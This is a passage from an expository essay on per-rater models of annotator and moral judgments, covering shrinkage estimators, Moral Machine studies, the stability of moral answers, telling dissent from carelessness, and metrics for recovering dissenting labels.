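Minimizing the penalized loss is the same as finding the most probable δ under a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ², because the prior's density is proportional to exp(−δ²/(2τ²)), and the negative logarithm of that is the penalty plus a constant. The same holds for a whole embedding *f*, with ‖*f*‖² in place of δ². A researcher who raises λ is in effect assuming that raters differ less.

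The effect of pulling a rater's parameters toward zero depends on the model's design. When a model adds the rater's embedding to the text, a zero embedding leaves only the shared layers, which are trained on everyone's labels. Most of those labels match the majority, so the shared layers mostly reproduce the majority label. When each rater has a separate output layer, setting its weights and constant to zero gives every item a probability of one half. A penalty on the size of those parameters therefore pulls predictions for a rater with few labels toward one half, unless the penalty is applied to how far the rater's weights are from a shared set of starting weights.

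AART's penalty, as printed by Mokhberian and colleagues, is on the embedding's length rather than its square, which changes how estimates shrink. In the one-shift model, a penalty of λ|δ| moves every estimate toward zero by λσ²/*n*, or to exactly zero if the observed deviation is smaller than that. With λ = 1 and σ² = 4, a rater with one label stays at the default unless the observed deviation exceeds 4. With sixteen labels, the threshold is 0.25.

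Even without a penalty, short training from a small starting value has a similar effect. With ordinary gradient descent on the squared error, each pass over the data moves the estimate a fraction η*n* of the remaining way to *d*, where η is the step size. After *T* passes from a start at zero, the estimate is

[1 − (1 − η*n*)<sup>*T*</sup>] × *d*.

With η = 0.01 and 20 passes, the factor in brackets is 0.18 for one label, 0.56 for four and 0.97 for sixteen. The formula for *w* with a ratio of 4 gives 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. The match is rough, and rougher for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the steps for each parameter, but the weight on a rater's own data again rises with the number of labels.

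If training starts from a random value instead, the factor (1 − η*n*)<sup>*T*</sup> is the fraction of that value that remains after training. For a rater with one label, 82% remains, so the model treats that rater much like the average rater if the random values are tiny, but gives the rater arbitrary traits if they are large.

### Lower total error, at the expense of unusual people

To derive *w*, we averaged the error over all raters and assumed that we know how much they vary. In the 1950s and 1960s, statisticians found that shrinkage lowers the total error even without assuming anything about how the true values are distributed.

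Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, considered the problem of estimating several unknown means, each observed once with normal error of variance 1. The usual estimate of each mean is its own observation. Stein proved that with three or more means, some other rule has a lower expected total squared error whatever the true means are. He argued informally that the observations are too spread out. If the squares of *N* means sum to *Q*, the squares of the observations sum to about *Q* + *N*, because each error adds 1 on average. Pulling all the observations toward zero corrects for this.

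James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple rule with this property. It multiplies every observation by

1 − (*N* − 2)/*S*,

where *S* is the sum of the squared observations. If the true means happen to be normally distributed around zero, (*N* − 2)/*S* is an unbiased estimate of 1 − *w*, so the rule works out from the data how much the individuals vary. When every true mean is zero, its expected total error is 2, compared with *N* for the usual estimates. A later version shrinks toward the observed average instead of zero and needs at least four means.

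Surprisingly, Ruth's labels can improve an estimate about Omar. Stigler (1990) explained this through regression toward the mean, which Francis Galton described in the nineteenth century. If we plotted true values against observed ones, the best-fitting line would have a slope below one, because extreme observations are partly due to luck. Ruth's labels help us estimate that line.

The James–Stein guarantee applies to the total error, not to the error of each estimate. In a simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, nine of ten true means lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Over a thousand runs, the James–Stein rule lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine means in that range, but it raised the error for the outlier from 1.08 to 2.04. The chapter describes statistical practice as conservative about "protecting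 individual inferences from the tyranny of the majority".

Stein noticed this in his original paper. He found that when all but one of *N* means are zero, the estimate of the exceptional one can have a squared error of about *N*/4. With 100 raters, this happens when one rater's true mean is ten standard errors from the rest. Shrinkage then halves everyone's estimate. The combined squared error for the 99 typical raters falls from 99 to about 25, while the dissenter's rises from 1 to about 25, so the total falls by half. Stein wrote that such a concentration of error might be "intolerable" for some purposes, and suggested dividing a large set of means into parts before shrinking.

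If opinions are normally distributed, shrinkage harms few raters. It increases the expected squared error only for those whose deviation from the average exceeds τ√(2 + σ²/(*n*τ²)). With four labels and σ²/τ² = 4, these are the raters more than 1.73 standard deviations from the average, about 8% of the population. The share grows with the number of labels but never passes 16%. Shrinkage is therefore useful for most purposes, but the raters it harms are the ones whose views a per-rater model is supposed to preserve.

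### Capping how far the estimate moves

In 1971 Efron and Morris proposed a compromise between full shrinkage and none, now known as the limited translation estimator. It shrinks ordinary cases in the usual way but caps the distance that any estimate can move. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, write the rule for an observed deviation *x*, in units of its standard error, as

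- *wx*, if |*x*| ≤ *k*/(1 − *w*)
- *x* moved toward zero by exactly *k*, otherwise.

(Their version writes *w* as *A*/(*A* + 1), where *A* is the variance of the true deviations in the same units.)

If Ines has four labels, with σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, the standard error is 1 and *w* is one half. If her observed deviation is −2, ordinary shrinkage moves it to −1, and her predicted score is 0. With a cap of *k* = 0.5, her deviation moves only to −1.5, and her predicted score is −0.5, which is on the correct side of zero. For a typical rater with an observed deviation of 0.6, both rules apply full shrinkage.

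Efron and Morris tested the cap on the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 turns at bat in 1970, predicting each player's average for the rest of the season. They deliberately included Roberto Clemente, whom they knew from other years to be an exceptional hitter. Clemente had hit .400 so far and went on to hit .346. Stein's method predicted .290 for him, and the capped version, a limited translation estimate, predicted .351. Efron and Morris calculated that, for this data, the cap lowers the worst expected error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52, where the raw average has an error of 1, and keeps 80% of the overall reduction in error from Stein's method.

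A cap limits how far a prediction can move from someone's record, whether or not that record is accurate. This helped with Clemente, whose early record was accurate, but it made the prediction for Thurman Munson worse. Munson had hit .178, near the bottom of the list, and then hit .316, the second-best average of the 18 players. His poor start was mostly bad luck. Full shrinkage rightly discounted it and predicted .244, but the cap lowered the prediction to .218.

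Rater embeddings are vectors. Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, extended the cap to vectors by limiting how far an estimate can move toward the average. They also derived the expected error of ordinary shrinkage, which grows in proportion to the squared distance between an individual and the average. With the cap, the error levels off as that distance grows. In their example, the cap gave up 10% of the reduction in error that shrinkage provides.

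### When opinion has two camps

A normal prior treats small deviations from the average as common and large ones as extremely rare. This suits a trait like general strictness, where people probably differ by degrees, but it is a poor fit for views on kind lies if most people accept them, a few reject them on principle, and hardly anyone is in between.

Koenker and Gu consider two equal camps with true values of −1 and +1 and errors of variance 1. The best estimate from an observation *x* is tanh(*x*), an S-shaped curve that flattens out near −1 and +1. A straight-line rule like *wx* can't match this curve. It moves people who clearly belong to one camp too far toward the center, and it leaves ambiguous observations in the middle, where nobody's true value lies.

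The difference is larger when one camp is small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of raters share the average opinion of kind lies, at +1, and 5% are two points lower, like Ines. Suppose also that a label's error variance is 4 and, for simplicity, that her observed deviation is exactly −2.

| Share of raters in Ines's camp | Labels needed with a two-camp prior | Labels needed with a normal prior of the same mean and variance |
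|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 19 |
| 1% | 10 | 99 |

A model with two camps only has to estimate which one Ines belongs to. Each of her labels multiplies the odds in favor of the small camp by the same factor, so if that camp were five times as rare, she would need only four more labels. Under the normal prior, a small camp appears only as a low variance, which implies that raters differ little from one another. Even the two-camp model predicts the majority view for Ines until she has given six labels, because a rare view needs more evidence than a common one.

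Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, found the same problem in a cancer study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in patients and healthy men. Most genes showed no real difference and a few probably showed large ones. For a gene with an observed difference of 4, the James–Stein estimate was 0.9. A more flexible method that estimated the shape of the distribution from the data gave 2.6. Efron says that shape was visible because there were so many genes, and that there would be little hope of seeing it with twenty cases. A model has the same difficulty with a pool that includes only one or two people like Ines, because it has no evidence in the data that her camp exists.

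A two-camp prior also misrepresents people who belong to neither camp by assigning them to one, however clear their record is. Koenker and Gu show that the expected error for such a person has no upper limit. They fix this by mixing in a second distribution that allows for values elsewhere. With camps at −2 and +2 and a 20% share for the second distribution, the worst expected error fell to about 1.67 times that of the raw estimate.

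### The opposite failure

Models still need shrinkage, because with little or none they fit the chance variation in a rater's few labels. In the baseball data, the unshrunk averages had a total squared error of 17.56, compared with 5.01 for Stein's method, and were less accurate for 15 of the 18 players.

To see the trade-off for raters, return to the invented example with σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, and ask how often a model would predict a rater's more likely answer to a kind lie. That answer is "fine" for the average rater and "wrong" for Ines. If the errors are normal, the chances are:

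| Labels | Average rater, no shrinkage | Average rater, with shrinkage | Ines, no shrinkage | Ines, with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 99% | 69% | 7% |
| 4 | 84% | 98% | 84% | 50% |
| 16 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 93% |

With one label, the unshrunken model treats both people alike and misclassifies nearly a third of ordinary raters as dissenters. The shrunken model is almost perfect for ordinary raters and almost useless for Ines. The contrast is even sharper if the label is a yes-or-no answer, because the unshrunken model repeats the label while the shrunken model always predicts the majority view. No intermediate amount of shrinkage works well for both people, because one label doesn't contain enough information to tell them apart. With sixteen labels, the choice of model hardly matters.

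Squared error can hide this. With one label, shrinkage reduces the expected squared error of Ines's estimate from 4 to 2.72, even though it puts her on the wrong side 93% of the time. The raw estimate is on the right side more often, but its misses are large.

Experiments by Mokhberian and colleagues show signs of the noisy failure. The researchers scored predictions of individual raters' labels by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. A model with a separate output layer for each rater scored 61.9 on MD-Agreement, below the 66.8 of a model trained only on the majority label. It also scored lower on a second dataset about offensive tweets (66.6 against 68.6) and on one about irony (57.3 against 58.6). AART, which penalizes its rater embeddings, beat both models on all three datasets.

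The gap was smallest on irony, where 74 raters labeled around 200 items each. This fits the explanation that output layers trained on few labels were fitting noise, but doesn't establish it. The gap on irony is within the variation between repeated runs, the datasets differ in many ways besides the number of labels per rater, and AART differs from the separate layers in more than its penalty.

Researchers also have to tell noise from dissent before training, when they decide whose labels to keep. Homan and colleagues flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, repeated the same answer, or took an unusually short or long time. They then inspected those raters' records by hand and excluded 31 people as unreliable. If a screen like this also removes real dissenters, as the quality control for MD-Agreement could, it lowers the measured spread of opinion, τ², among the remaining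 raters. A model that sets its shrinkage from that spread will then pull the remaining dissenters more strongly toward the majority.

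## How well can one person's moral judgments be known from a few answers?

Researchers have tried both extremes, fitting each person alone and pulling everyone toward a group, on data from the Moral Machine, one of the largest collections of moral judgments. This website asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. For example, the car might have to either hit three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the light or swerve and kill the child and two adults inside it. The dilemmas combine twenty types of character, including pregnant women, doctors and dogs. A session has thirteen dilemmas, and the average visitor answered about fourteen.

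The site generates its dilemmas largely at random, so few visitors judge exactly the same one, and most dilemmas have no meaningful majority label. A dissenter in this data is therefore someone who weighs lives differently from most people.

### A separate model for every voter

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors, whom they call voters. They describe each outcome as a vector *x* of 23 features, mostly counts of each type of character. Each voter has a vector of weights *β*, and the probability that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

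Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. They choose each voter's *β* to make that voter's own answers as probable as possible, without reference to anyone else's.

Fourteen answers can't determine 23 weights. Each answer only requires *β* · (*x* − *z*) to be positive, where *x* is the outcome the voter chose and *z* is the one they rejected. As long as no comparison is a linear combination of the others, some *β* meets all fourteen requirements whatever the answers were, and multiplying that *β* by ten improves the fit. Even a visitor who answered by tossing a coin would get a perfect fit. The method doesn't assume that a voter is close to the group, but it places many ordinary people far from the group by chance.

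Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that fourteen comparisons may be too few for accurate individual models. They tested the learning step on 20 artificial voters with ten features each, and measured how often the learned weights led to the same group decision as the true weights. The decisions matched 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. With twenty features, which is closer to the real number, 30 comparisons gave a match of 74.6%. These figures probably overstate the accuracy of the individual models, because errors in different voters' weights partly cancel in a group decision. With 40 voters instead of 20, ten features and 30 comparisons gave 89.3%. The artificial voters were all drawn from one normal distribution, so the test included no small group with distinct views.

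For the real voters, the researchers averaged all 1.3 million weight vectors into one. Given two outcomes, the averaged model picked the same one as the separate models, combined by a voting rule, 98.2% of the time. Averaging therefore loses little of what the separate models contain, but the 98.2% figure doesn't measure how closely those models match the voters. Noothigattu and colleagues report no tests on dissenters or on held-out answers from individual voters.

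They expect much of the noise from careless visitors to cancel out in the average, but unusual views partly cancel too. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyzed averaging for two groups whose weights are known exactly and reported honestly. The minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputed cases, and the shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge. In their model, a minority of 20% that agrees with the majority on half of all choices wins about 16% of the disputes. If the groups agree on only a sixth of choices, it wins about 6%. So even perfectly recovering a dissenter's weights would not give that person a proportionate say in an averaged decision.

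### Borrowing from other respondents

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, took the opposite approach. They first reduce the characters to 18 more abstract features, such as "old" or "female", so that a choice about an elderly man also bears on elderly women. Then they assume that each person's weights come from a normal distribution around the weights of a group, such as a country:

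*w<sub>i</sub>* ~ Normal(*w<sup>g</sup>*, Σ<sup>*g*</sup>).

The model estimates the group's average *w<sup>g</sup>* and covariance Σ<sup>*g*</sup> together with each person's weights. This is partial pooling, and it shrinks those weights toward the average as any normal prior does.

The covariance records which values tend to go together. Suppose the weights on infants and on pregnant women have a correlation of 0.8 across the group and equal spreads. If someone's answers show a weight on infants two standard deviations above average, the model predicts that their weight on pregnancy is 1.6 standard deviations above average, even if they have never judged a case with a pregnant woman. The model therefore needs far fewer answers from people whose values combine in the usual way. But its prediction is wrong for a person who cares greatly about infants and gives pregnancy no special weight,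 and it needs that person's answers about pregnancy to correct the error.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 respondents. They trained it on eight answers per person and predicted the other five, grouping between 4 and 128 respondents at a time. Accuracy rose with group size for the full model but stayed flat for a version that fitted each person independently and so couldn't use other people's answers. The full model was also more accurate than versions that gave everyone the same weights, so eight answers carried some information about the individual.

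These are averages over all respondents, though, and Kim and colleagues did not separately score predictions for people far from the group. Because such people are very rare under the normal prior, predictions for them could get worse even as average accuracy rises.

Individual models have done better in later work with more answers per person. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project by Lee and colleagues with a food charity in Pittsburgh, where many participants made as many as 100 comparisons and models of individuals predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. With 180 to 300 answers per person, small networks trained on one person's data made fewer errors than a language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned on everyone's answers. Neither result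 is strong evidence about how well models can predict people who gave only five or ten labels.

### How often people change their answers

Even with more labels, nobody's moral judgments would be perfectly predictable, because people sometimes answer the same question differently. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) showed 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and again six to eight days later with the characters renamed. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should act. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. All 288 people had passed an attention check on both occasions.

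In the larger study in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), 52 people chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On three choices where over 99% of answers favored the same patient, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three controversial choices, they gave it only 86% to 88% of the time. Dissent is by definition concentrated on controversial items, so a dissenter's most informative labels are probably among the least stable.

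Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On the controversial choices, people took longer on average to give an answer that differed from their usual one, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1. They also changed their answers more often when the weights inferred from their other answers made the two patients nearly equal. Keswani and colleagues likewise found more changes among their 404 participants on choices that people's own weights made difficult. Depending on the choice, 6% to 20% of answers in that study differed from the person's usual one.

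Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session of about 60 answers. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible choices, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. The gap between these figures is not a fair measure of how much more people resemble themselves than each other, because the models of different people used all their sessions and so had up to ten times as much data and less random error. When the researchers simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, two models of the same simulated person still agreed on only 88.6% of choices. Much of the apparent inconsistency therefore comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers, and most raters give far fewer.

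Some changes in a rater's answers may be improvements rather than noise. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts for subjectivity, which is not a moral question, and later scored them again. The raters' second scores correlated with their own first scores at 0.58 and 0.42, but the two sets of second scores correlated with each other at 0.68. Perhaps the raters had come to understand the task in the same way. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) uses the consistency between raters' earlier and later labels as part of a study of how their competence develops.

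### Why inconsistency caps accuracy

Suppose Ines would call the deathbed lie wrong on nine days out of ten. A model that receives only her identity and the text does best by always answering "wrong", which will match her label 90% of the time. No amount of data or computing power can improve on this, because its inputs don't indicate which kind of day it is.

In general, if a person gives their more common answer to an item with probability *p*, the best possible accuracy on that item is *p*. Boerstler and colleagues' measure estimates *p* directly, so their controversial choices imply a ceiling of about 86% to 88%. (The true ceiling is a little lower, because they identify the usual answer after the fact. Someone who tossed a coin twenty times would appear to have a "usual" answer 59% of the time.)

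Studies with only two occasions measure something else, the chance *r* that the two answers differ. If the occasions are independent,

*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (1 + √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

This assumes that every item is equally unstable. At the other extreme, a person might be perfectly consistent on most items and toss a coin on the rest. The coin-toss items would make up a share 2*r* of all items, and the best accuracy would be 1 − *r*.

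| Answers that change between two occasions | Best accuracy if all items are equally unstable | Best accuracy if some items are coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 96% | 92% |
| 14% | 92% | 86% |
| 20% | 89% | 80% |
| 25% | 85% | 75% |

The last row corresponds to the roughly 25% inconsistency that Abercrombie and colleagues found in language tasks, if we treat those labels as yes-or-no answers.

The ceiling matters more for dissenting labels than for labels in general. Suppose a rater's considered judgment differs from the majority's on 10% of items, and the rater gives the opposite of their considered answer 7.6% of the time (the 14% row). About 9.2% of this rater's labels are true dissents, and 6.8% are slips on items where the rater agrees with the majority. A model that correctly predicted every considered judgment would therefore match only 57% of the recorded dissenting labels. For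 a rater who truly dissents on 40% of items, the figure is 89%.

Keswani and colleagues' results suggest that the ceiling has a real effect. They split participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of the models fitted to their successive sessions. One type of individually trained network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The ceiling may not explain the whole gap, because the unstable group also seemed to weigh more features, which makes a person's judgments harder to learn.

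A ceiling on how accurately a model can match someone's labels doesn't limit how accurately it can predict their considered view. A model could predict Ines's view of deathbed lies correctly and still miss the label she gave on a bad day. And if she changed her mind for good in March, a model that used the dates of her labels could exceed a ceiling calculated without them.

### Can five labels tell dissent from carelessness?

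Suppose a rater departs from the majority on two of five items. Suppose also that ordinary raters depart on 10% of items, dissenters on 40%, and careless raters, who click at random between two answers, on 50%. Finally, suppose that 90% of raters are ordinary, 5% are careless and 5% are dissenters. These numbers are invented, but the method works for any others.

If a rater departs with probability *q* on each item independently, the chance of exactly two departures in five is 10*q*²(1 − *q*)³. That is 0.073 for an ordinary rater, 0.313 for a careless one and 0.346 for a dissenter. Multiplying by the prior shares gives 0.0656, 0.0156 and 0.0173, and dividing each by their sum gives the posterior probabilities:

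- ordinary: 66.6%
- careless: 15.9%
- dissenter: 17.5%

The rater is most likely ordinary. If not, dissent and carelessness are almost equally probable, because a dissenter is only 1.1 times as likely as a careless rater to produce this record.

More labels of the same kind quickly rule out an ordinary rater but are slow to distinguish a careless rater from a dissenter. After 8 departures in 20 labels, the probabilities are 2% ordinary, 39% careless and 59% dissenter. After 40 in 100, there is still a 12% chance that the rater is careless. We would need about 146 labels with the same rate of departure to reach odds of 19 to 1 that the rater is a dissenter rather than careless.

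The 5% prior for carelessness may also be too low for unscreened online workers. In Keswani and colleagues' study, 183 of 1,410 participants (13%) failed at least one attention check. People can fail a check without clicking at random throughout, but if 15% of raters were careless and 80% ordinary, a rater who gave the same five labels would have a 38% chance of being careless and a 14% chance of being a dissenter.

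### Evidence that would separate them

Counting departures ignores which items they were on and whether the rater would repeat them. Asking the same five questions again is much more informative. Suppose a dissenter repeats an earlier answer 86% of the time, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's reversal rate suggests, and a careless rater 50% of the time. Suppose also that an ordinary rater's departures are fresh slips, so that such a rater departs on any repeated item with a 10% chance. If all five answers come back the same, the result is:

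| Evidence | Ordinary | Careless | Dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 departures in 5 labels | 66.6% | 15.9% | 17.5% |
| 40 departures in 100 labels | 0% | 11.8% | 88.2% |
| 2 departures in 5, and all five answers repeated | 5.3% | 5.4% | 89.4% |
| 2 departures in 5, both on the one topic where a dissent was expected | 25.8% | 6.2% | 68.0% |

Under these assumptions, five repeated questions provide about as much information as 95 new ones. The advantage is smaller if ordinary raters have a few real disagreements with the majority, since they would repeat those too. The design of the repeats also matters. A rater who always clicks the left button looks perfectly consistent unless the researcher swaps the options, as Boerstler and colleagues did. A rater who remembers the question may repeat the old answer.

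The last row of the table uses consistency within a topic. Suppose that exactly two of the five items are about kind lies, and that the dissenters are people like Ines who object only to those. If a careless or ordinary rater departs on two items at random, both will be the ones about lies one time in ten, since there are ten ways to choose two items from five, whereas these dissenters would depart on both every time. But the researcher has to name the topic beforehand, because almost any two items have something in common and someone who looks for a pattern afterward will usually find one. Ines might also sort cases differently from the researcher, for example by whether the person lied to had asked for an honest opinion.

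Response times are a limited guide to whether an unusual answer is a mistake. Kim and colleagues suggest that when someone takes a long time and then chooses wrongly, a model should treat the choice as a mistake rather than a sign of bad values. Boerstler and colleagues found that unstable answers took longer, which gives this some support. But a slow answer could also come from a dissenter who thought hard before disagreeing with everyone, and an attentive person with firm views may answer quickly.

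A better way to check for carelessness is to ask a question that involves no moral dispute. Boerstler and colleagues included patients who would die sooner with a transplant than without one, and discarded any session in which a participant gave such a patient the kidney. Unlike the screening for MD-Agreement, this check shouldn't exclude an attentive person with very unusual values.

People's stated reasons can show why their choices changed. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. These people may have grown tired or worked out what mattered to them, and a model should reflect the change only in the second case. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't distinguish the two explanations and that future studies should collect people's reasoning.

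*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a system for learning one person's moral judgments from a few answers. The person sees a few examples of an agent's behavior and gives a judgment with one to three sentences of explanation. A language model then lists features the person may be relying on and suggests others, and the person can correct it. In two studies with 30 participants in total, nine of whom judged dilemmas about self-driving cars, the system captured individual definitions of good behavior significantly more accurately than the baselines. The sample is small, and suggesting new considerations to people might change the views the system is meant to record.

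Ines called it wrong to flatter a bad novel, and one sentence explaining why could be enough to show how far her objection extends. We could predict her answer about the deathbed lie if she wrote "lying is always wrong," but not if she wrote "writers deserve honest readers." Someone who clicked at random would probably struggle to write either reason.

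## How could one tell whether a dissenter's judgments have been recovered?

To find out whether a model has captured Ines's views, a researcher can hide some of her labels during training (the test set) and compare them with the model's predictions. Suppose the test set has 100 labels, and Ines departs from the majority on 15. A model that always predicts the majority label would score 85% without learning anything about her.

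Splitting the score into two measures gives a clearer picture. Recall on dissenting labels is the share of those 15 labels that the model predicts correctly. Invented dissent is the share of the other 85 labels on which the model wrongly predicts that she disagrees with the majority.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall on dissenting labels | Invented dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the majority label | 85% | 0 of 15 (0%) | 0 of 85 (0%) |
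| Always predicts the opposite | 15% | 15 of 15 (100%) | 85 of 85 (100%) |
| Model A | 85% | 9 of 15 (60%) | 9 of 85 (11%) |
| Model B | 80% | 12 of 15 (80%) | 17 of 85 (20%) |

Model A recovers most of Ines's objections but is no more accurate than the model that recovers none. Model B recovers even more but looks worse than both on accuracy. As the second row shows, recall should be reported alongside invented dissent, because a model that predicts dissent everywhere has perfect recall.

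For yes-or-no labels, let *d* be the share of items on which a rater dissents, *r* the recall and *f* the rate of invented dissent. Accuracy is then

*dr* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*).

This is higher than the majority model's 1 − *d* only if *dr* > (1 − *d*)*f*, meaning that more than half of the dissents the model predicts are real. For Ines, recall would have to be at least 5.7 times the rate of invented dissent. A model built to maximize accuracy should therefore give the majority answer whenever dissent seems less likely than agreement. With only a few labels from each rater, dissent nearly always seems less likely, so the model gets the best expected accuracy by regressing toward the majority.

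### What counts as a recovered dissent?

A model can have recall above zero on Ines's dissenting labels without having learned anything about her, because a real model sometimes mispredicts the majority label of a new text. If a model that ignores rater identity is wrong about the majority on 20% of the texts where Ines dissents, it matches 20% of her dissenting labels by accident. The figure to report is how far a per-rater model's recall exceeds that of a model with no rater information. Another check is to give the per-rater model the wrong rater's identity and see whether its recall falls.

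An item's majority label can depend on who happened to rate it. In MD-Agreement, about two thirds of all dissenting labels come from tweets that split raters three to two, and five different raters could easily have reversed many of those majorities. Recall of dissenting labels on tweets that split four to one would be better evidence that a model can represent someone who is really in the minority.

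Recall can also fail to show progress. In the earlier example with a ratio of 4, two labels on kind lies lower Ines's expected score from 1 to 0.33, so the model's probability that she says "fine" falls from 73% to 58%. The model still predicts "fine", so recall stays at zero. A ranking measure would reflect the change, such as the probability that the model gives a higher chance of dissent to a randomly chosen dissenting label than to a randomly chosen agreeing one.

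### What the usual measures can show

Most published comparisons use some form of F1, usually macro-F1, which calculates F1 for each possible label and averages the results. A rare label therefore counts as much as a common one, but a rare label isn't necessarily a dissenting one. If few tweets are offensive, a model can raise its macro-F1 by finding them even when all the raters agree about them.

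Mokhberian and colleagues calculate macro-F1 in two ways. Their global-level F1 pools every label in the test set, which gives more weight to raters with more labels. Their annotator-level F1 avoids this by scoring each rater separately and then taking the mean. For example, one rater might have 1,000 test labels and nine others ten each. If the model gets 90% of the first rater's labels right and half of each other rater's, pooled accuracy is 87%, but the average over raters is 54%.

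Whether F1 is averaged per rater or pooled can change which model ranks higher. The model with separate output layers scored lower than the majority-label model on the per-rater average but higher on pooled F1 on all three datasets, for example 74.2 to 72.0 on MD-Agreement.

Prolific raters can't fully explain the reversal, because it was also large in the irony dataset, where raters contributed similar numbers of labels. A model can also raise its pooled F1 by learning how often each rater gives each answer. Suppose one rater calls 80% of texts ironic and another calls 20% ironic. A model that ignores the text and always predicts "ironic" for the first rater and "not ironic" for the second has a pooled macro-F1 of 0.80, but its macro-F1 averages only 0.44 when computed separately for each rater.

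Averaging over raters gives Ines the same small weight as everyone else. If dissenters are 5% of raters and a new model raises F1 by 30 points for each of them but leaves it unchanged for everyone else, the average rises by 1.5 points. On MD-Agreement, the standard deviation of this average across repeated runs of the same model was 0.7 to 1.5 points.

The gap in accuracy between groups of raters is a more direct measure. Mokhberian and colleagues compare accuracy for the quarter of raters who agree least with the majority to accuracy for everyone else. If a model always predicted the majority label, the gap would equal the difference between the two groups' rates of agreement with the majority, so a large gap is a sign that the model's predictions are pulled toward the majority. A small gap is harder to interpret, because predicting labels by coin toss would produce no gap, and a model can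 narrow the gap by getting worse for ordinary raters. The low-agreement quarter will also contain careless raters, whose labels no model could predict well. Xu and Jurgens add that such comparisons describe a disparity but don't establish what outcome would be fair.

Other measures are based on items. The disagreement on an item is the share of its labels that differ from the majority, so votes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1 give 0.4. Mokhberian and colleagues correlate this figure, across items, with the disagreement among the model's predictions for the same raters. If a model predicts the same label for all raters on every item, its predicted disagreement is always zero and the correlation is undefined, so the measure can be used to detect complete regression toward the majority.

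The correlation between predicted and true disagreement can't show whether a model has shrunk the dissent, because correlation ignores scale. If the true disagreement on three items is 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and a model predicts 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the model predicts only half the disagreement. The correlation also ignores who dissents. If Ines alone condemns the flattery and the model predicts that Ruth alone does, the predicted disagreement is right but the model is wrong about both women. Xu and Jurgens describe newer measures that test whether a model preserves the pattern of who agrees with whom, which should detect a swap like this.

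Lowmanstone and colleagues use normalized squared error, which is the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, divided by the square of the rating scale's range. It suits ratings on a scale, where missing by four points is worse than missing by one, and it allows comparisons between scales of different lengths. But a model can lower its error by hedging. For a yes-or-no label on which Ines dissents 15% of the time, always predicting the majority label gives an error of 0.15. Predicting a 15% chance of dissent on every item lowers the error to 0.1275, even though it doesn't identify which items she objects to.

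### Five test labels

Even with a good measure, having few labels per rater limits testing as well as training. Suppose a rater has 46 labels and dissents on 15% of items. If a researcher puts a random 10% of labels in the test set, it will include about five of this rater's labels, of which 0.7 on average are dissenting. With exactly five labels, there is a 44% chance that none are dissenting, which leaves recall undefined. If exactly one is dissenting, recall can only be 0% or 100%.

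Estimating one person's recall to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take nearly 100 dissenting test labels if true recall is about a half. To provide that many at the same rate of dissent and the same 10% split, the person would have to label about 6,400 items.

The researcher could instead train ten models, each with a different tenth of the labels hidden, so that each of the 46 labels is tested once. That would test about seven dissenting labels. If the models predicted three of them correctly, a 95% interval for recall would still run from about 16% to 75%. Putting more of the dissenting labels in the test set would make the estimate more precise, but would leave the model fewer examples of the rater's dissent to learn from.

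The split that Lowmanstone and colleagues used leaves little evidence about each rater. Their version of MD-Agreement has 500 raters with about 51 labels each, and they tested on 5% of the labels. Each rater therefore has 2.6 test labels on average, of which perhaps 0.4 are dissenting. Their procedure also keeps at least one label from every rater in the training set, so a rater who gave only one label never appears in the test. They adjust for this by controlling for each rater's number of test labels. They also give more weight to raters with more test labels, whose error estimates are steadier, so prolific raters again have more influence on the result.

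Pooling dissenters can show whether a model recovers dissent in general. Two hundred raters like the one with 46 labels would supply about 138 dissenting test labels. That is enough to estimate the model's combined recall on them to within about eight points, or somewhat less precisely if its errors cluster by rater.

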